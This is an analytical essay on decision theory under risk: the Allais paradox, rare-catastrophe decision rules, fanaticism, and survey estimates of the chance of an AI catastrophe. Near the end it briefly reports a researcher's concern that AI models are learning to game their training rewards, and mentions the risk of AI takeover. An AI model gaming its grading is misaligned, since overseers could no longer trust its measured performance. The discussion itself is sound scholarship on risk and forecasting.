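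Regret must be very strong to reconcile the Allais choices with expected utility. Let 100 million francs have a utility of 1, an ordinary loss a utility of 0, and winning nothing after refusing the sure prize a utility of −d. An expected utility maximiser will choose A if d is more than 10 × u(500) − 11. This means d must be above 11.4 for square-root utility, and above 5.4 for logarithmic utility with 10 million francs already in hand. Since the regret arises only 1% of the time, it has to be many times as bad as winning 100 million francs is good. Some people might feel that much regret for years, but it would be surprising if nearly half of a large sample did.

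Regret also can't explain the difference between the two choices when both options in each choice depend on the same draw. Tversky and Kahneman's money managers faced choices of this kind, and many still showed the Allais pattern. Someone who takes D and draws ticket 1 has missed the same 100 million francs as someone who takes B and draws it. Giving up a guarantee may hurt more than giving up a long shot that would have won, but that explanation relies on the certainty of option A rather than on what the person missed.

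A more general worry is that people could make any set of choices count as consistent by describing the outcomes more finely. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea could claim that tea chosen over coffee is a different drink from tea refused for water. To prevent this, Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Regret might pass this test, but merely having refused coffee presumably would not.

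With that limit, the axiom still rules out some preferences. But it can no longer settle the argument between Savage and Allais, because that now depends on whether it is rational to mind having turned down a sure thing. People who think it is can choose A and D without giving up the axiom, while others will call those choices a mistake. Defining outcomes more finely also makes the axioms harder to apply, because they require preferences among all possible lotteries. One of these guarantees "nothing, after very nearly being certain to win", and it is hard to say what such a guarantee would be.

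Buchak rejects this response and devotes part of her book to arguing that her theory isn't expected utility with more complicated outcomes. In her theory, cautious people care more about the worse possibilities when they choose, but they need not expect to feel anything in particular if they lose. This describes many prudent people better than assuming that they expect enormous regret, and it keeps the disagreement with Savage explicit.

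Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, take a middle position. They let the value of what happens depend on what would have happened otherwise, and build this into the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. In one of their examples, a hospital has a single kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. Most people will think one patient's death less bad if a fair lottery decided who got the kidney, because the patient who died had a chance of getting it. An expected utility maximiser who looks only at who got the kidney can't prefer the lottery both to giving the kidney to the first patient and to giving it to the second, because the lottery's expected utility is an average of the utilities of those two options and can't be higher than both.

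Bradley and Stefánsson show that expected utility requires two separate assumptions. The first is that what happens in one state of the world shouldn't affect how you rank results in another. The second, which they call ethical actualism, is that only what actually happens matters, not what might have happened. Samuelson uses the second to support the first in his argument about the coin, but they show that the first doesn't follow from it. They find both assumptions too demanding and conclude that rationality doesn't require people to maximise expected utility. In their theory, a person who cares about missed chances can choose A and D, or prefer the hospital's lottery, and still maximise a consistent measure of how desirable things are.

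Saying openly that missed chances matter and that the person has broken the axiom is more honest than redescribing the outcomes until the axiom holds. That doesn't make every such concern reasonable. Someone who would feel just as bad about drawing ticket 1 after choosing D can't use regret to justify treating the two choices differently, and should probably change one of them, as Savage did.

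## Decision rules proposed for rare catastrophes

Expected utility theory weights a disaster by its probability, as it does any other outcome, so halving the probability halves the amount the disaster subtracts from an option's value. A large enough loss can therefore outweigh everything else at any probability above zero. For example, a disaster that becomes 1,000 times less likely but 10,000 times worse counts for ten times as much.

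Some critics of expected utility think it gives rare catastrophes too little weight, and others think it gives them far too much. On some assumptions, extra caution about bad outcomes favours ending the human species early to avoid a small risk of a terrible future.

### Chichilnisky's axioms

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, begins with a property called rare-event insensitivity. A decision rule is insensitive to rare events if, whenever it ranks a lottery x above a lottery y, there is some probability ε greater than zero such that the rule still ranks x above y after any change to their payoffs in any set of states with a total probability below ε. This property is separate from the similarly named psychological finding that people respond too little when a probability changes.

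Expected utility has this property if utility is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good or bad any outcome can be. Suppose the worst possible outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has 1, and that x has an expected utility of 0.80 and y has 0.78. Changing the outcomes in states with a total probability of ε can lower x's expected utility by at most ε and raise y's by at most ε. The gap is 0.02, so changes confined to states with a total probability below 1% can't reverse the ranking.

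Economists often assume bounded utility because otherwise a gamble like the St Petersburg coin game can have infinite expected utility. Without the bound, the proof fails because, however small ε is, some outcome would be bad enough to reverse the ranking.

In *The topology of fear* (2009), Chichilnisky traces insensitivity to rare events to an axiom that the economist Kenneth Arrow called monotone continuity. The axiom concerns a series of events, each contained in the one before, with no state common to all of them, such as a flood above one metre, above two metres, and so on without end. Suppose you prefer option a to option b. Under the axiom, if you go far enough along the series, you must still prefer a even if its outcome in that event becomes death. You must also still prefer a if b's outcome in that event changes instead, however good the new outcome is. Chichilnisky proves that,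 with bounded utility, a ranking satisfies monotone continuity if and only if it is insensitive to rare events.

Arrow saw that, under the axiom, anyone who prefers one cent to nothing must still prefer the cent when it comes with a small enough chance of death. He admitted that this might sound outrageous at first, but people do make such trades, for example when they drive a little further for cheaper petrol. Chichilnisky thinks a reasonable person can refuse the cent however small the chance of death, yet accept a small risk of death for a billion dollars or for a drug that might cure a deadly cancer.

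She therefore drops monotone continuity and requires three things of a decision rule:

- The value of a lottery is a linear and continuous function of the utilities it gives in the different states.
- The rule is sensitive to rare events, so it must not have the property defined above.
- The rule is sensitive to frequent events, so it can't look only at the most extreme states.

Expected utility satisfies the first and third requirements. Chichilnisky proves that every rule satisfying all three has the form

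W(x) = μ × (expected utility of x) + (1 − μ) × Φ(x),

where μ is strictly between 0 and 1. The new term, Φ, is a "purely finitely additive" measure. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, so the probability of an infinite list of separate events, taken together, is the sum of their individual probabilities. Φ breaks this rule. It can give a weight of zero to every state, and to every finite group of states, but a weight of 1 to all the states together.

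For example, suppose a town faces possible floods numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on in order of increasing size, and flood n has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. If a lottery's utilities approach a limit as n grows, Φ can be that limit. Without a flood wall, the town has a utility of 1 in floods 1 to 19 and 0 in every larger flood. The wall costs a little, so with it the town has a utility of 0.99 in every flood.

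| | Expected utility | Φ | W, with a weight of 1% on Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0.999998 | 0 | 0.989998 |
| Wall | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The chance of disaster is only about two in a million, so an expected utility maximiser doesn't build the wall, but someone who follows Chichilnisky's rule does. Someone following the rule would still build it if the disaster began at flood 50 or flood 5,000, because the value of having no wall would never quite reach 0.99. In effect, the rule deducts a fixed amount for a catastrophe at the extreme end, however unlikely, plus the usual amount in proportion to its probability.

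### What the extra term changes

Chichilnisky's proof supports a narrower claim than her conclusion that expected utility underestimates rare catastrophes. It shows what happens as probabilities shrink towards zero, not that expected utility ignores a given 1% risk. The threshold ε depends on the two lotteries. If their expected utilities had been 0.0002 apart instead of 0.02, ε would have been 0.01% instead of 1%. Any probability above zero can change which option has the higher expected utility if the two are close enough. A 1% chance of falling from the best outcome to the worst lowers expected utility by 0.01, which is enough to reverse any choice where the other option was less than 0.01 behind.

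The new term also doesn't help with many practical decisions. If a regulator has a finite list of scenarios, each with its own probability, no purely finitely additive measure exists, so the rule reduces to expected utility. Chichilnisky accepts that her approach agrees with expected utility when there are no rare events.

Where the term does apply, it can give very different values to nearly identical risks. Suppose the town without a wall would be destroyed by floods 20 to 1,000 but survive anything larger. The probability of disaster is almost the same as before, but Φ is now 1 instead of 0, and the case for the wall disappears. The term also gives no credit for making a catastrophe less likely. In the original example, a measure that halved the chance of disaster would leave Φ at 0. Φ would rise only if the measure removed the disaster from the extreme end or made it less severe. The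 shoppers who paid a large premium to cut a risk to zero showed a similar preference, and it is hard to see why a planner should share it.

Chichilnisky gives the example of an electricity company that wants to maximise its expected output and also minimise the chance of a blackout. The company can combine these aims without any new axioms. If it subtracts from its expected output a fixed penalty multiplied by the probability of a blackout, it is maximising expected utility with a low utility for blackouts.

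She also offers her rule as a solution to the Allais paradox, using a version from Kahneman and Tversky:

| | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $2,400 for certain | 82% |
| | $2,500 with probability 0.33, $2,400 with probability 0.66, nothing with probability 0.01 | 18% |
| Second choice | $2,400 with probability 0.34 | 17% |
| | $2,500 with probability 0.33 | 83% |

Chichilnisky subtracts an amount θ from the value of the risky option in the first choice, to represent the extra weight people give to the 1% chance of nothing. With u(0) = 0, both popular choices are consistent if 0.33 × u(2,500) − 0.34 × u(2,400) is between 0 and θ. For someone who values every dollar equally, the difference is 825 − 816 = 9, so any θ above 9 makes the two choices consistent.

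But her theorem doesn't justify subtracting θ from only one option, so doing that describes the certainty effect without explaining it. The gambles can be represented by 100 tickets, with ticket 1 paying nothing in both risky options and tickets 2 to 34 paying $2,500. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, and the two choices differ only in what those tickets pay. Any rule that is linear in the utilities of the states, as hers must be, therefore ranks the options the same way in both choices. Moving the winning tickets could make the rankings differ, but the pattern would then depend on which tickets counted as the extreme ones.

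### Asteroids and the choice of weight

In *Asteroids*, Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) applied the rule to asteroids about 16 km across, which strike about once every 100 million years and could wipe out humanity. They assumed that no such impact would happen for 30 years and that an impact after that would permanently destroy $120 trillion of output a year. They put the expected cost at about $500 million if future losses are discounted at 3% a year, and about $4 million at 10%. Their estimates for global warming were in the trillions of dollars at most of the rates they used. They thought it defied common sense for human extinction to count for so much less.

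To correct this, they priced extinction at $600 trillion and gave it a weight of 1 in 100,000, which adds $6 billion. They concluded that the world should spend about a tenth as much on preventing asteroid impacts as on preventing global warming, which would raise asteroid spending from the current $3.9 million a year to $170 million.

That conclusion doesn't follow from their figures. Their estimate for catastrophic global warming was about $66 trillion, 11,000 times $6 billion, not ten times. Dividing the $1.7 billion then spent on global warming by 11,000 gives about $155,000, less than the asteroid budget they wanted to increase. To reach a tenth, they would have needed a weight of about 1 in 90. With a weight of one half, the cost becomes $300 trillion, and they acknowledge that spending that much would leave nothing for anything else.

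Chichilnisky and Eisenberger call the choice of weight "somewhat subjective". The axioms require only that it lie between 0 and 1, which allows anything from cutting the asteroid budget to spending everything on it. They suggest estimating the weight from the marginal utility of avoiding extinction, but people who disagree about the weight will probably disagree about that utility too.

The asteroid figure is low partly because the calculation counts only lost output and heavily discounts losses in the distant future, which is a simpler explanation than expected utility. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1% in the same formula raises the figure to about $8.7 billion, a larger increase than the catastrophe term produces. Someone who thinks $500 million is far too little for the end of humanity can keep expected utility and value extinction differently.

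Hammond (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, admires the ambition of Chichilnisky's work but points out that it gives up countable additivity. Statisticians rely on that property whenever they integrate a density to find the probability of a range of outcomes, such as a flood between three and four metres. The rule is also difficult to apply in practice to lotteries whose utilities never settle towards a single value, because the proof that a suitable Φ exists for them relies on the axiom of choice and gives no formula for calculating it.

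Hammond describes three other ways to handle the problem. The first, based on work by Jacques Drèze and Michael Jones-Lee, stays within expected utility. If your utility is now 0.9, no amount of money could raise it above 1, and death counts as 0, then no payment can compensate you for a chance of death above 10%, but some payment can compensate you for any smaller risk. The second gives rare events an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any ordinary positive number. People compare options by ordinary expected utility and use rare events only to break ties, so a catastrophe has almost no influence, which is the opposite of what Chichilnisky wanted. The third allows for events that nobody has thought to include by treating the decision maker's own future evaluation of the options as uncertain. Hammond conjectures that one theory could combine all three and keep countable additivity, but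 he leaves the proof to future research.

### Risk aversion and human extinction

Buchak's theory gives extra weight to bad outcomes without using infinitely many states or a separate term for catastrophe. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) asks what the theory implies for humanity's long-term future. He is responding to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to improve that future. Longtermists usually argue for this view by comparing expected values.

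His model measures the value of a future by the total pleasure people experience minus the total pain. One unit is a year of extraordinarily happy life for one person. A donor can do nothing, give to a charity that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to an imaginary charity that works towards a painless end to humanity. There are four possible futures:

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
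|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Either charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. Under expected utility, the donor should clearly help prevent extinction, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

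Pettigrew then uses Buchak's formula with the risk function r(p) = p^1.5. Someone with this attitude thinks a 50% chance of 100 units is worth about 35 for certain, which he considers moderate risk aversion. The happy future now gets a weight of (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 3 in 100 million. The miserable future gets 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5, or about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future therefore counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, although it is 100 times less likely. In millions of units, giving to prevent extinction has these effects:

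| Effect of the donation | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Higher chance of the happy future | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Higher chance of the miserable future | −10 | −15.2 |
| Mediocre future instead of extinction | +1 | +1.5 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 |

The charity that hastens extinction has almost exactly the opposite effects, so the risk-averse donor should prefer it to doing nothing.

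Pettigrew argues that this might apply even to people who are not risk-averse themselves. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers deciding whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five would accept the risk and three would not. He thinks the leader should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them when someone could get hurt. Since many future people will probably be risk-averse, perhaps everyone should choose cautiously on their behalf.

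He doesn't endorse the conclusion as practical advice. He says he doesn't know what to conclude and hopes the paper won't change where anyone donates. Many readers will see the conclusion as a reason to reject one of his premises, such as the theory of value or the use of Buchak's rule for moral choices.

The result is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows. In Pettigrew's model, the ranking reverses if the exponent in the risk function is below about 1.41, or if the chance of the miserable future is 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 10 million. It also reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future about three times as good without making the miserable one worse. Pettigrew found that the ranking holds under large changes in the probability of extinction, but this offers limited reassurance because the comparison depends mainly on the two extreme futures. No available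 evidence could distinguish a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of misery from a 1 in 25 million chance.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that someone who fears a miserable future should try to prevent it directly, for example by reducing the danger of permanent totalitarianism. Whatever your attitude to risk, a given cut in the chance of misery is better if it makes a happy or mediocre future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. They also think that voluntary extinction is unlikely, and that any realistic attempt to hasten extinction would cause suffering and could make a miserable future more likely. This convincingly answers the practical proposal but, as they acknowledge, leaves open whether a risk-averse person should prefer early extinction if there were no other way to reduce the chance of misery.

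They also dispute the lesson of the climbing example. The leader might turn back because it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without their consent, which has nothing to do with averaging attitudes to risk. And choosing by the attitudes of future people can be impossible when the choice affects who will exist. For example, a child born now might have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and grow up cautious, while a different child born later would certainly have a satisfactory life and grow up bold. Whichever child the parents have, that child's attitude to risk would imply that they should have had the other.

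Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reaches a related objection through the Allais paradox. Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, both have the usual Allais preferences. Someone must choose a policy for them, and a draw from 100 tickets decides what they receive:

| | Person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
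| | Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second policy | Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| | Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Both prefer the second policy, which gives Afryea a certain million and Beom-seok a 10% chance of five million. But on every ticket the two policies pay the same pair of amounts, though sometimes to different people. If you add up everyone's welfare before allowing for risk, as Pettigrew does, the policies are equally good. Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means looking at the gamble each person faces, and therefore choosing the second policy. This method fails for people who may never be born, because they have no level of welfare in the futures where they don't exist. We therefore can't use it to judge whether extinction would be better or worse for them.

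In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to an earlier draft, Pettigrew answers that only the risk function needs to be justifiable to the people affected, and that the theory of value can settle the rest. Mogensen finds it hard to see how choosing the first policy could respect two people who both want the second. Mogensen has the stronger argument, but the exchange concerns only the claim that everyone should choose cautiously for future people. The original result still holds for a donor who is personally risk-averse and accepts Pettigrew's other assumptions.

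### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers would avoid such conclusions by ignoring very small probabilities, because they worry about fanaticism. A decision rule is fanatical if it would give up any certain benefit for any chance, however small, of a large enough prize. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet today and promises you a reward tomorrow. Under such a rule, if you think there is any chance the promise is true, and there is no limit to how much a reward can be worth, you would agree once the promised reward was large enough.

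Chichilnisky's complaint that expected utility is insensitive to rare events applies when utility is bounded. Expected utility is fanatical only if utility is unbounded above, so the two complaints don't apply to the same version of the theory. If utility has no upper or lower limit, expected utility is sensitive to rare events but fanatical.

In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a similar rule in 2019, but his personal threshold was about one in two quadrillion, smaller than Buffon's by a factor of 200 billion. Monton accepts that the choice is partly subjective, but someone who adopted Buffon's figure would ignore many risks that regulators take seriously.

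The result of using a threshold also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose you ignore chances below 1 in 100,000, and a journey carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, made up of 1,000 kinds of accident that each have a one in a million chance. If you consider each kind separately, you will ignore them all. The philosopher Petra Kosonen considers a version of the rule that ranks the outcomes and ignores only the extreme ends of the ranking. This avoids the problem because all the deaths fall at the same end, where their combined chance is too large to ignore.

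Ranking the outcomes doesn't prevent trouble when decisions come in sequence. Suppose you ignore chances below one in a million, and a boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overheating and then a 1 in 2,000 chance of exploding if it overheats. The overall chance of an explosion is one in two million, so you turn down a safety valve that costs $1. If the boiler then overheats, the chance of an explosion is far above your threshold, and you might pay $5,000 for the same valve. Waiting therefore costs you $5 on average, instead of $1. Kosonen has shown that people who ignore small probabilities are open to money pumps, much like people who show the Allais pattern.

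Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every answer has a serious drawback. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten happy years. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly die at once.

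Someone who approves of every trade, and of the whole series, is reckless. Someone who refuses at some point must hold that a drop of a thousandth in the chance of success matters more than any increase in the reward. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and bounded utility leads to it. The only other option is to approve of each trade but not of the series, which means accepting circular preferences.

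In a 2022 paper, Hayden Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. One of his arguments concerns facts that have nothing to do with the decision, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. Under some plausible assumptions, a person who rejects fanaticism has to let uncertainty about such facts affect their choices. They may even turn down a long shot while knowing they would accept it if they learned the facts, whatever those turned out to be. This is strange, but people who find it less strange than giving their wallet to the stranger can reasonably still reject fanaticism.

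Wilkinson himself raises a further difficulty in *The unexpected value of the future*, which is that expected values may not be able to rank our options at all. An option's expected value can fail to exist if extremely good and extremely bad outcomes don't become unlikely fast enough as they become more extreme. One solution he considers is a risk-sensitive theory such as Buchak's, which would bring back the question of how much extra weight bad outcomes should get.

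Someone who ignores probabilities below some threshold still has to decide which probability to compare with it. Suppose a million people could each pay for an equal part of a project that would lower the risk of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. Each contribution would lower it by 1 in a billion. If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody pays, although everyone would support the whole project. Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities therefore doesn't justify neglecting humanity's long-term future. Such a rule justifies ignoring a catastrophe only if its total probability is below the threshold, and whether that is true of AI depends on which estimate one accepts.

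## Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe

The certainty effect describes how people weigh probabilities they are given. Allais could tell people the odds, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so researchers have to ask people to estimate the chance of one. The estimates range from near certainty to well below one in a million, and part of that range comes from how researchers ask the question.

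### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about events less than two years away. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the medians in the first two rows below. The third row comes from the full report, and the experts in that row are the AI specialists.

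| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

These figures date from just before the release of ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. The answers behind the medians also varied enormously. Seven participants put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Among the rest, the lowest 5% of answers were about one in a million or less, and the highest 5% were 37% or more.

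Participants first made their forecasts in private and then debated them in teams, with cash prizes for the explanations their teammates found most useful. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed the institute's research director about the results. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger put little weight on this convergence, because news about AI during those months might have caused it. He remembered one exchange in which an expert relied on the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

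The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to spend months debating it, so the experts who stayed were probably more worried than their colleagues.

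The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked both groups' accuracy on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-run risk they saw, so their track records don't settle the dispute. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to this happening by 2025, while experts had given 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the average probability they had given to the actual outcome was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. These results count against any low estimate of risk that depends on slow AI progress, but they don't show that fast progress is deadly.

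### Percentages and odds

Alongside the tournament, the institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates it recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The institute then went back to the same sample with a different form. It first showed people ten events with known probabilities. They included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in a value for X, so that there was a "1-in-X" chance of a given outcome, such as human extinction by 2100. The tournament report gives these medians:

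| Outcome by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", beside the examples | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The estimates fell by almost six orders of magnitude. On the second form, the typical respondent thought extinction from AI was a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president. Yet AI's share of the total risk, going by the medians, only changed from two-fifths on the first form to half on the second. People seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how the risk from AI compares with other dangers, but very little idea of how likely it is.

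Karger suspected that people often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000, so he tested whether examples of rare events would help. Rare events are easiest to read as odds, which is presumably why respondents also answered in odds. But because the examples and the odds format were introduced together, the experiment can't show which one lowered the estimates. The format could have lowered them because people mostly see percentages between 5 and 95, as in election forecasts, and associate long odds with lotteries. The examples could have lowered them by showing how small a probability can be, and may also have hinted at how small an answer the researcher expected. To separate the two effects, the institute would need four groups, with percentages or odds, and with or without examples.

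Some evidence suggests that the examples affected people's estimates. When the institute cut the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability left. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be badly calibrated, or might only mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, they have no number in mind, and the median mostly reflects which examples the researchers picked.

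The odds people gave are probably too low, even though people had more information when they gave them. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger used a rate of one asteroid impact that could wipe out humanity every 100 million years. At that rate, the chance of one before 2100 is about 1 in 1.3 million, more than ten times the typical respondent's answer of 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes combined. That answer could be right only if nuclear war, pandemics and AI added almost nothing to the risk, and if either humanity would survive nearly all such impacts or astronomers could rule one out.

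The percentages are no more reliable. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier US survey in which the most common answer for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. She called herself an optimist about AI in an interview but, when pressed for a number, put the chance of extinction at around 15%, a risk most people would not accept on a flight.

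### Whether experts would change their answers too

In September 2024 Karger said that the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tried the second form on superforecasters or experts. An employee, writing in a personal capacity below the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. A reduction by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, would lower the AI experts' estimate from 3% to 1 in 20,000.

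In the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2030, the median superforecaster gave one in a million and the median AI expert 1 in 5,000, so neither group was limited to whole percentages. Their estimates for 2100 could still depend on the form of the question. The public's median for 2030 was also tiny, at 1 in 100,000, yet their estimate for 2100 fell sharply when the form of the question changed.

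In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute was testing better ways to ask people for low-probability forecasts. The experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, used events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings, so that researchers could compare the answers with the truth, which nobody can do for extinction. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. The institute's later review of the tournament's accuracy still listed methods for low-probability forecasts as future work. Even a method that works for bee stings might fail for AI, because disagreements about AI are mostly about how the world works rather than about statistics that people could look up.

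### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In one version of a question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. This makes 5% a poor summary of researchers' views.

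The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey of experts, from May and June 2026. They estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Each gave one set of answers for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another for a world where it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The medians were:

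| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high if progress is rapid. In that case, they put the chance that a catastrophe from any cause kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 15%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, compared with roughly 30% if it is slow. These figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's 3%, which is for the much more extreme outcome of everyone being killed.

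The highest estimates come from people who had chosen to hear about the danger. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard that March. The speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after the event.

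People answered the question from the 2023 survey, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer was 50% before the event and 70% afterwards, which overstates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by just one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed where they were. Newcomers moved most, with 9 of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject going up and none going down. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 went down and none went up.

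The choice of ranges may have mattered as much as the audience. The lowest was "Under 5%", which the form described as very unlikely or impossible, and the middle option was a coin flip. Someone who put the chance at 4% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at one in a billion. This is the opposite of the list that ended with a newborn becoming president. An audience that came to hear this speaker would probably have given high estimates on any form, but a median of 70% from this one is weak evidence of how the same people would have answered with a "1 in X". The survey also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, though it was anonymous.

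Specialists are also making stronger statements in public. *Forbes Australia* reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, had said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". "High" could mean a wide range of probabilities, as Khan's optimistic 15% suggests. Still, his statement is hard to reconcile with the median expert's estimate, a few months earlier, of a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under rapid progress, unless most takeovers would kill less than a tenth of humanity.

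### Five per cent or one in a million

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, the same as the chance of rolling a 1 on a 20-sided die, the arguments about ignoring tiny probabilities don't apply. Nobody who defends a cut-off sets it nearly that high. If the chance is one in a million, whether to ignore it depends on the cut-off. Buffon's limit of 1 in 10,000 would exclude the risk, but Monton's far lower one would not.

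Whether the risk falls below Buffon's limit also depends on the time span. The superforecasters' median estimate is one in a million by 2030, which is below the limit, but 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, by 2100, which is far above it. Someone who only ever looked a few years ahead could ignore AI for the whole century, even if they thought the risk over the century was substantial.

People who give high estimates usually describe how the catastrophe would come about. Christiano worries that training rewards AI models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. In the 2026 expert survey, forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society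 less time to adapt. Those who attributed most of the total risk to AI thought AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

Some people who put the chance at around 0.1% have considered the opposing arguments at length. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 forecasters and experts discussed their disagreements about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. (Karger gave 25% and 0.1% in his interview.) The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the project and largely came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates hardly changed.

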